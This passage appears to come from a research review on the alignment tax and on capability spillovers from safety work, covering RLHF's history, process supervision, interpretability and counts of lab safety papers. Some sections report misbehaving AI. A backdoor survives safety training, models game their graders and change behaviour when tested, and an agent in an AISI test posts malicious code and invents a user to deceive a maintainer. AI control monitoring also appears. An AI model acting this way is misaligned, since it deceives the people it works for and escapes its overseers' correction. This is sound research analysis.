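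The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. Much of the drop came from the tests of everyday reasoning and simple science, where the model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points each. Developers could avoid some of the expense by adding the documents late. When the researchers used the documents only in the last 1% of training, the final rate of misaligned choices was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were used throughout.

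In this case, designing for adoption produced a method that slightly reduced capability rather than increasing it. Choosing the easier method also didn't sacrifice safety among the options tested. Filtering the data took more work and helped less than adding the extra documents, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. This result goes against the steering argument, though one project can't show how the requirement affects a whole field.

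One important failure was that the extra documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which Dung and Mai count as a failure mode of RLHF and the methods closest to it that need few resources. Adding the documents to those methods wouldn't have removed this failure mode.

### Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

A tax of a few points on a small model matters less if it disappears on larger ones. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews earlier work in which RLHF made models below about 10 billion weights less capable but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Canale found no study that directly measured how the effort of alignment grows with model size, and proposed describing it as

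$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $B$ is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target for one risk, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants to be measured. If the total budget grows in proportion to $N$, alignment's share of it shrinks toward zero whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. This is the same condition that Christiano set in 2017, in a form that researchers can test.

Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The computation needed to correct expressed risky attitudes grew as model size to the power of 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly grew. But both exponents seemed to rise toward 1 among the largest models. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify.

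The pilot also included a backdoor, a bad behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior. When they didn't, it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. The backdoor was easier to remove when the trainers knew what to look for, which fits Wei Dai's concern about problems that developers overlook. A falling alignment tax on visible faults is therefore weak evidence of what it would take to find the others.

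### Process supervision

Some experiments find a capability gain. The best-known involves process supervision, which rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only a correct final answer, even one reached by faulty reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, compared two kinds of reward model, a model that scores another model's work. One kind was trained on final answers, and the other on 800,000 human labels of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. For each test problem, a version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 difficult problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with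 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

The training data for these large reward models differed in other ways, so the team also ran a smaller comparison with identical solutions, in which process supervision again performed better.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. Since it also worked better, they said it had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. But their test was whether the selected solution had the right final answer, which measured ability rather than safety. They also used process supervision to train only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment couldn't show that process supervision makes a model behave better.

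An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues, on easier problems, gives better evidence of a safety benefit. Process and outcome supervision led to similar numbers of correct answers, but with process supervision, fewer correct answers were based on bad reasoning. This made the model modestly more trustworthy with little or no loss of performance, though it required more labeling.

The OpenAI result is much closer to what the steering argument predicts, because the capability gain was clear and the safety gain was mostly inferred. Other researchers soon treated the method as a way to improve performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes it in a survey of such techniques and puts its advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%.

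Later developments make the spillover look smaller. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models, including ones that score each step, were crucial to developing reasoning models until early 2025. Some open attempts to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, relied on step-by-step rewards. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied using them in its public documentation for o1. DeepSeek-R1 then showed that a model could learn very well from a much simpler reward, in which a short program checks whether the final answer is right. This became the prevailing method.

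Process supervision therefore contributed to early work on reasoning models, but developers found a way to get the same ability without it, so it probably affected only the timing of capability gains. The episode should also worry people who hope that negative taxes will make developers adopt safer methods. Process supervision had an advantage only over the outcome supervision of 2023. Once better outcome supervision existed, checking every step looked like extra work again, and much of the field moved to rewards that ignore how a model reaches its answer.

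### Safety through better reasoning

Reasoning can also help a model recognize a harmful request. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and finds that the three safest were all reasoning models. It attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect on their own answers. Those models also differ from the others in their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

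In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training on its own raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The two findings are compatible if reasoning makes a model safer only after training teaches it to use its reasoning for safety. The method in *SAVeR²* trains models to do this.

How strongly this supports the steering argument depends on who develops the reasoning ability. Companies were going to build reasoning models regardless of what safety researchers did, so using the models' existing reasoning ability to detect harmful requests needn't accelerate capability gains. A safety team that tried to improve general reasoning in the hope of improving safety would be doing capability research and, judging by these numbers, could easily make the model less safe.

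### The case for seeking negative taxes

AE Studio, an alignment research company, thinks the economic pull toward more capable AI is too strong to resist, so it wants safety researchers to seek out methods that make AI both safer and more capable (a "negative alignment tax"). Its ideal is a technique whose safety benefit can't be separated from its usefulness, so that a careless developer who copies it gets both. It doesn't count every useful by-product of safety research as a success.

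One possible way to improve safety and capability together is to build concern for other people into an AI's own goals. The AI would have to predict how its actions affect others, which might make it better at working with them. AE Studio acknowledges that this is speculative. With process supervision, developers kept the better reasoning and could drop the checks on each step, which shows how difficult it is to keep a safety benefit tied to a capability gain.

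One objection is that companies would find and adopt such methods anyway, so a grant would mostly change who finds them first. This objection is strong for obvious improvements to existing training, but weaker for odd ideas that might take ten years to produce results. AE Studio wants governments to fund these odd ideas, and compares them to solar power, which cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30.

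The comparison to solar power is a good one, but it undermines a strict competitiveness requirement. Solar would have failed that requirement for decades, and it became competitive because governments and companies paid for it while it was still expensive. A funder could use the same argument to support Scientist AI before it is competitive.

A negative measured tax also doesn't guarantee that a method is competitive. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a safety method that raises a model's ability by 2 points, or on ordinary training that raises it by 5. If it chooses the safety method, the measured tax is −2, but a rival that chooses ordinary training ends up 3 points ahead. Most of the experiments compare a model with its earlier version, but a developer in a race has to compare it with the model the same money could have produced.

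### How far the experiments reach

All these studies measure how current models behave on current tests. *Alignment Pretraining* used questions with two answers because its models couldn't do longer tasks, and it measured which action a model would choose, not whether it could carry out a dangerous plan. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test could still behave differently once it is capable enough to recognize the test.

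Many of the taxes are also small enough that they could be noise. Each full training run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which made it impractical to repeat runs and measure how much the scores vary by chance. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in a review cited by *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On the evidence here, a 30-point loss is real, but a funder shouldn't choose one method over another because it gains half a point and the other loses 1 point.

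The biggest gap in these experiments is that none of them trains a slow design, such as a Scientist AI or a model built by iterated amplification, and compares it with an ordinary model of the same size. Every method with a measured tax changes the data or the updates in an otherwise standard recipe. Until LawZero or somebody else makes that comparison, a funder who rejects slow designs for their performance is relying on predictions like Dung and Mai's.

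## Two case histories: human feedback and interpretability

Case histories can help explain why researchers chose a method and what happened after companies adopted it. Training experiments can't explain either, because they start once somebody has chosen the method. RLHF is the case people argue about most, because it began as a safety project and became a standard part of commercial language models.

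### How RLHF reached commercial models

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and set out to show that it could work. He considered using a program to stand in for the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. The first project, which trained simulated robots and Atari game players, was surprisingly successful.

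Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, hoping to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Christiano left the company at the start of 2021.

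*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the product, InstructGPT. GPT-3 first learned to imitate example answers that contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and further training made GPT-3 more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so GPT-3 was learning to do what customers wanted.

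This training took about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and it made up information about half as often when working from a supplied text. Much of what it had learned was to follow instructions, whether good or bad. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as many without that instruction, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

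Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. A company that cared only about sales could have reached the same conclusion. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that two months later it had 100 million monthly users.

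### Christiano's defense

In January 2023 Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF and why he still thought it was a good idea. His main argument was that researchers have to solve basic problems before they can make much progress on harder ones. It is difficult to study how RLHF fails, or to persuade anyone that the failures matter, before it works. He also argued that a lot of older alignment research dealt with problems that would matter only if AI needed an impractical number of human ratings, so it was useful to learn that AI doesn't need that many.

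More ambitious methods also build on RLHF. In debate, for example, a model must learn from the verdicts of a judge whose time is expensive. Christiano added that putting ideas into practice teaches researchers which plans are too complicated to work. He thought a safety field that avoided anything useful might do hardly any engineering, and would then struggle to implement its own proposals.

He didn't think RLHF had done much to speed up AI. In his view it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, worked nearly as well. He thought RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that somebody else would then be more certain to develop it. Like Guest and colleagues, he expected safety researchers' accidental contributions to capabilities to be small.

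Christiano also disliked the idea of delaying AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He argued that people would then underestimate what AI could do for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed.

He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. It might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These estimates include his part in OpenAI's early language model training as well as RLHF. He thought safety researchers' help with training language models was stronger evidence that they had done harm than any of their work on RLHF.

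### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was surprised that anyone would call RLHF unimportant to revenue just after ChatGPT's success. He regarded RLHF as roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that these effects were worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

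Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it very easy to try, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained by imitating good conversations would have had much the same reception. As evidence, he pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and its successor trained with RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, the successor was only modestly better.

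They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own version, except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't count this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization.

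Habryka also accused defenders of RLHF of inconsistency. He said they had told him in earlier conversations that their work was valuable because it might not happen otherwise, yet they also defended it by saying that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen eventually. He saw the benefit in doing it early, before it had much commercial value, so that work on the next problem could start sooner.

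One reader suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, which could decide whether a company is willing to release a product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon seemed to offer a test. Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had used imitation learning without RLHF, and on that basis Habryka took the chatbot's strange behavior as a sign that imitation wasn't good enough for a viable product. Someone else blamed careless training, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence either way, because the discussion relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

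The InstructGPT paper has better evidence about the alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks that other researchers had assembled to teach models to follow instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Training GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers worked slightly better than training it on either collection. So other groups were working on the same problem by 2021, but their results were clearly worse for OpenAI's customers. Someone else would probably have built a useful assistant, but RLHF probably made the first ones better.

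### From $10 billion to weeks

Much of the disagreement about the $10 billion came from definitions. Habryka was counting everything that companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He guessed that about half of this could vary from year to year and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. For his $10 billion estimate to be right, ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount. Once Christiano understood what Habryka was counting, he was happy to agree that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2% to 5%.

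Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought that raising investment by 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Including all other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

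Most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about the extra money. Habryka expected it to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending does, so he guessed that each dollar would matter three to five times as much. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also expected the money to attract further investment, and thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He said he was very uncertain about the multiplier, and neither had data that could settle it.

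These estimates are for the release of a product, not for the research behind it. To get from one to the other, let $A$ be the number of weeks by which the release brought AGI forward, $s$ the share of that effect that depended on RLHF, and $r$ the share that would have happened anyway because others would have developed RLHF. The research is then responsible for

$$A \times s \times (1 - r) \text{ weeks}.$$

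Habryka thought that $s$ was at least a half. With $A = 12$, $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the research brought AGI forward by 4.8 weeks. Someone closer to Christiano's view might choose $A = 2.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.8$, which gives 0.1 weeks, or less than a day. Apart from Habryka's half, the values for $s$ and $r$ are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on these two variables. The results differ by a factor of 48, while the values of $A$ differ by a factor of only about 5, so better estimates of how much money ChatGPT attracted would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

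People who agree on the number of weeks can also disagree about the harm. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2023, Paul Christiano said that slowing AI overall would be very good, but that he was less sure about ChatGPT, because its release had made governments start to prepare. He guessed that if developers slowed down by a year at that point, they would later make up half to two-thirds of the delay by picking up the easy improvements they had missed. Habryka was more worried about the number of companies involved, and thought regulation would be much harder to pass with both Microsoft and Google in the race. Another reader replied that large companies often support rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public demand regulation.

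### Whether the early start paid off

Christiano's defense depends on researchers having follow-up work to do once RLHF works. He admitted that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and only became useful with later models. He had expected debate and task-splitting to show interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger.

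He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with small models. In Soares's serial-time model, the field could not spare those years. Christiano could still argue that an early start pushed developers toward a cleaner method with a reward that people can adjust, instead of a collection of hacks.

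Timing also matters for the competitiveness requirement. A cheap and useful method starts earning money as soon as it works, but its main safety benefit may come only with models that don't exist yet. A funder who counts both benefits but ignores their timing will tend to overrate such methods.

The benefits now look less certain. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, lecturing in Toronto in November 2026, described RLHF as a temporary fix. It rewards a model for high scores, which isn't the same as teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an AISI test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and invented a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion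 to undermine governments* that Christiano also said models can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behavior in response.

RLHF may not be mainly to blame for this. Developers now also train models with programs that check final answers, and a model can learn to cheat those as well. But the warning casts some doubt on the view that RLHF was a first step toward something better. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. In Patel (2026), a second interview titled *Paul Christiano*, he expects that better graders and fixes for this kind of cheating will help for the next few generations of models. But nine years after the first RLHF project, he doesn't think that any single current approach, including the methods RLHF was meant to prepare the way for, has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

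### Whether the requirement produced RLHF

Christiano published his demand for secure, competitive and scalable methods in 2017, the same year he began working on RLHF at OpenAI. His own account gives a reason for the project that is separate from this demand. Having people evaluate what an AI does was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and nobody could build the more ambitious versions without it. A researcher who had never thought about races between developers could have chosen RLHF because it was tractable.

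The number of human ratings still mattered, because the main doubt about the approach was whether it would need too many. The first project was partly a demonstration that a manageable number was enough. But any method has to be practical to run before anyone can study it, and that is a much weaker requirement than matching the best system a rival could build.

The InstructGPT paper states the requirement explicitly, warning that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption". The requirement also seems to have influenced the design. After ordinary RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing in some training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but still lagged behind it on others. The requirement's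 clearest effect was therefore to limit a loss of ability. The big improvement in usefulness came from training the model on what people preferred, which was the project's purpose from the beginning.

OpenAI also had customers, so it would have had good commercial reasons to build InstructGPT even without a theory about adoption. Other researchers had already used human feedback for translation, dialogue and story writing. The history of RLHF is good evidence that alignment research can spill over into large capability gains, but only weak evidence that the competitiveness requirement caused them.

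Christiano himself doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as rare but disastrous errors, questions whose answers people can't easily check, or models whose answers leave out information they seem to have. A funder could apply this test along with a competitiveness requirement, since a project that only made raters happier would meet the requirement but fail the test.

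Even research that meets Christiano's test can have spillovers. One project he favors is building small examples of dangerous behavior, such as an agent that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer. A reader objected that a realistic example might need a more capable agent, perhaps one rewarded for exploring, and that the demonstration would show everyone how well exploration works. Christiano thought that researchers could give weak systems the motives needed for the demonstration without making them more capable. Such an agent would not need to be competitive, so the competitiveness requirement would not be the cause of any spillover.

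### Interpretability and faster language models

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks. Their discoveries don't have to be efficient to use, and they don't have to improve a product, so studying the field can help show whether safety research contributes to capability gains without a strict competitiveness requirement.

The best-documented case starts with Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Anthropic's researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

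Other researchers used the finding to design faster models. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every word in a text with every other word. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. State space models carry a running summary forward instead, so twice as much text takes only a little more than twice the work, but they used to be worse at predicting language.

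To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested both kinds of model on two small tasks related to induction heads. In one, a model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and has to answer "2". Attention solved this every time, while an earlier state space design called GSS scored 78%. On the other task, recalling what had followed a special symbol, GSS scored only 7%. The researchers concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular items and comparing them, and they designed a new layer, H3, to do both. H3 solved the two tasks almost perfectly.

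They then trained small models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between GSS and the transformer, a large gain for an idea taken from two toy tasks. But the best models combined a state space model with a little attention, and among these hybrids H3 was only 0.2 points better than GSS. The H3 hybrids also generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that speed came from the state space design, which people were using before anyone had studied induction heads.

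In a follow-up paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including Bengio, extended the set of tasks and used them to develop a replacement for attention. Their model with 335 million weights predicted text as well as a transformer while using 20% less training computation. The replacement ran twice as fast as highly optimized attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 100 times as fast on texts of about 64,000.

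Both papers credit interpretability research, so this is a real spillover, but its lasting importance is much less clear. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post, presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. The interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan replied that other papers had credited interpretability before, but that as far as he knew none of these claims had led to a real advance in capabilities, especially not one that lasted as models grew. He was writing soon after the two papers came out, when it was too early to know how they would influence later designs.

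A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* likewise thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. The commenter also warned that a paper introducing a technique is not reliable evidence that the technique works. The warning is sensible for H3 and Hyena, whose designers ran the tests themselves on fairly small models.

Others see a much larger influence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that years of work on how attention behaves, including its tendency to focus heavily on a few words, has led to many fundamental improvements. The paper counts informal analysis by people trying to fix their models as interpretability. By that broad definition, interpretability has obviously helped capabilities, but much of the work was never safety research. Interpretability could also help capabilities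 less visibly, through education. One critic noted that machine learning courses often use the interpretability work of Chris Olah, a founder of the field, and thought that it probably makes people better engineers.

### What to publish

H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. They argue that the answer varies from case to case, depending on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommend showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organizations first, and publishing the rest widely.

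Some researchers wanted more caution. In the discussion of the H3 case, one argued that any general insight into neural networks will probably help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people are working on them. This researcher recommended studying narrower questions whose answers would mainly help alignment, such as what a model values. Another commenter replied that one more idea may hardly matter to capability researchers if they already have many ways to make progress, while a single workable idea could matter a great deal to alignment researchers, who have very few. Narrow projects are also less likely to reveal problems that nobody has thought of.

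Other researchers saw little reason to treat interpretability as especially dangerous. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post agreed that people should hold back a result if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities, but said the same is true of any other kind of research. Another researcher thought barriers to publishing would do more harm than the spillovers, because the barriers would make it hard to build a thriving academic field.

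Hobbhahn and Chan's rule probably would not have prevented H3. The induction heads work described how existing transformers learn, and holding it back for the right reason would have required foreseeing that someone would use it to design a replacement for attention. The rule works better for results with an obvious use, such as a faster way to train models.

The interpretability case shows that safety research can produce capability spillovers without a competitiveness requirement, though the requirement could still affect their size. RLHF had to be affordable and had a much larger commercial impact than H3, as the steering argument would predict. But RLHF makes models do what people ask, which customers will pay for, while the induction heads work only explained a mechanism inside models. That difference could account for all of the difference in commercial impact.

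### The missing comparison

Measuring the counterfactual effect of RLHF research requires knowing when others would have developed RLHF and how good their version would have been. The best available evidence would be a laboratory that developed RLHF without help from Christiano's circle, and Habryka asked for such an example. One is hard to find because people move between companies. Irving took his experience to DeepMind, and many of Anthropic's early staff came from OpenAI, so similar work at either company is weak evidence of what would have happened without the original team.

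A more practical test would be to give users two versions of the same chatbot, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF, and see which they keep using. That would help settle how much of ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF, but it couldn't show how soon somebody else would have developed the method.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People study RLHF because ChatGPT became famous, and H3 because its designers said where they got the idea. Safety projects that had no effect on capabilities don't get this attention, and neither do ideas that researchers withheld, like the ones Kulveit's group decided not to publish in 2023. To estimate how often spillovers happen, someone would have to list the safety projects of a given year, say 2018, before finding out what became of them.

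If Christiano is right about his own career, such a study might find that an obvious, competitive method has a smaller counterfactual effect, good or bad, than its fame suggests, and that an odd project that would fail a competitiveness requirement may have a larger one if it works. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he said that RLHF was the natural thing to do and would have happened at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He thought his later theoretical research was unusual and difficult enough that it might never happen without him.

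## What laboratories study and what they pay for

Famous cases are a biased sample, but researchers can also count all the safety papers that AI companies publish. If the competitiveness requirement steers research, most of the papers should be about methods that make AI more useful, and few about designs that are safe from the start. The adoption argument predicts that developers will leave costly safety methods unused, which researchers can test with records of spending and releases.

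### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers that could help developers build AI unlikely to cause large-scale harm, provided they appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. The report places each paper in the category that fits it best and assesses what each kind of research would do for a company's products.

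| Research area | Papers | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Large and direct |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Allows high-stakes uses, may lower peak performance |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Some lessons for improving models |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Might make models less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | Large |
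| Safety by design | 2 | None soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | None, except wider deployment |
| Small models built to misbehave | 1 | Little |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Some, as agents spread |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | None, except wider deployment |

The safety-by-design category covers alternatives to ordinary deep learning that might be fundamentally safer. Some researchers want to prove that a system's risk is below a set limit. Others work on agent foundations, where they try to define ideas such as agency precisely enough to design AI from clear principles. Still others try to copy the structure of the human brain. The three companies published two papers in this category in two and a half years, or 2.5% of the total.

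The steering argument predicts this, as well as the large number of papers on human feedback. The rest of the table fits the argument less well. Interpretability came second even though its commercial benefits are indirect. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than its business. Honesty would be very valuable to customers, but only three papers were about it.

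Companies may have done more work on honesty than they published, because a result that improves a product is worth keeping from competitors. If so, commercially useful work makes up a larger share of their research than the table shows. Companies also have a safety reason to withhold some work on robustness, because publishing it could help attackers.

The human feedback category includes debate and iterated amplification as well as RLHF, so it doesn't show how much work went to slow methods. If ten of its 31 papers were about debate or amplification, slow approaches would account for 12 of the 80 papers, or 15%. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor methods that were nearly ready to use, because the benefits would come sooner and more reliably.

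They also expected safety by design to stay neglected, and control to grow if outside researchers showed it was promising. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but more trusted model check its code. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied on several such measures, including automated monitoring, isolated working environments and classifiers that block actions inside the company. Control went from having no papers to being part of a company's argument for safety in about two years. Developers can add it to an existing model, which suits a competitiveness requirement, but it does little to make the model more capable.

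### Companies and universities

Comparing companies with universities can help show whether a pattern is specific to companies or common to the whole field. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With a language model's help, they classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. When they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

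This is some evidence that competition leaves room for safety research. But Strauss and colleagues count RLHF and similar training as alignment, so a paper about making a chatbot more helpful could raise the companies' share.

The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found that only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation. Work on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, made up about 1.6% of the companies' papers and 0.8% of the universities'. Work on misinformation made up 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. This looks like commercial steering, because customers notice a coding error much sooner than a misinformation campaign. However, the companies' percentages are based on only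 24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation.

Strauss and colleagues blame the concentration on alignment on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely catastrophes and treats the model itself as the source of danger. Many critics of the competitiveness requirement make the opposite complaint, that companies do too little about catastrophes. People can see the same concentration on alignment as too much or too little attention to speculative risks, depending on what they think alignment research achieves.

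Published work may also be getting less informative. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Their citation counts are also incomplete. The InstructGPT paper has about 13,000 citations, but their data include only an earlier version, with no citations recorded. Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

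A later count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025. A language model estimated from each title alone the chance that the work was about safety. The analysis rounded these estimates to yes or no, so a title with a 55% chance counts as much as one with a 99% chance. This rounding could matter a lot for work on human feedback, since Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

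### Why work on safer designs is rare

Companies prefer research that improves their products within a year or two, so profit alone can explain most of this pattern. Looking at researchers who have nothing to sell helps distinguish the effect of profit from that of the competitiveness requirement.

They don't seem to have filled the gap. Delaney and colleagues say that companies would find it hard to move away from deep learning partly because even academics haven't developed a good alternative. This suggests that part of the problem is how hard it is to make progress on alternatives. Someone studying the inside of a language model can run an experiment this week and publish it in a few months, while someone trying to define agency precisely may spend years without a result that anyone can check. This interpretability work also impresses the technical people companies want to hire.

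The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Soares works, was once one of the main supporters of agent foundations. By 2024 it had moved away from the field because it no longer expected significant results in time. In Kokotajlo's terms, this is partly a failure of date competitiveness, since the research might have been valuable if powerful AI were further away. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a researcher giving up a potentially safer approach because it was slow. But the institute was also pessimistic about how much the work would produce, so we can't tell from its decision how much the lack of time mattered.

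Funders' records would be better evidence than any count of papers. If reviewers had scored proposals separately for safety, tractability and cost, researchers could look for proposals that scored well on safety and tractability but were denied funding because of cost. The share of papers on safe designs could be low whether there were many such proposals or none.

### What alignment researchers say about spillovers

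Researchers' own attitudes could also push the field toward capability gains. In spring 2024 AE Studio, the company that favors negative alignment taxes, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, whom it describes as grant-funded. About 70% disagreed that alignment research should be avoided if it has some chance of advancing capabilities (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

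This result supports only limited conclusions. Almost any discovery about neural networks has some chance of advancing capabilities, so even a cautious researcher could reject a rule that broad. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. They were also giving opinions about what others should be allowed to do, which are a poor guide to what they were working on themselves.

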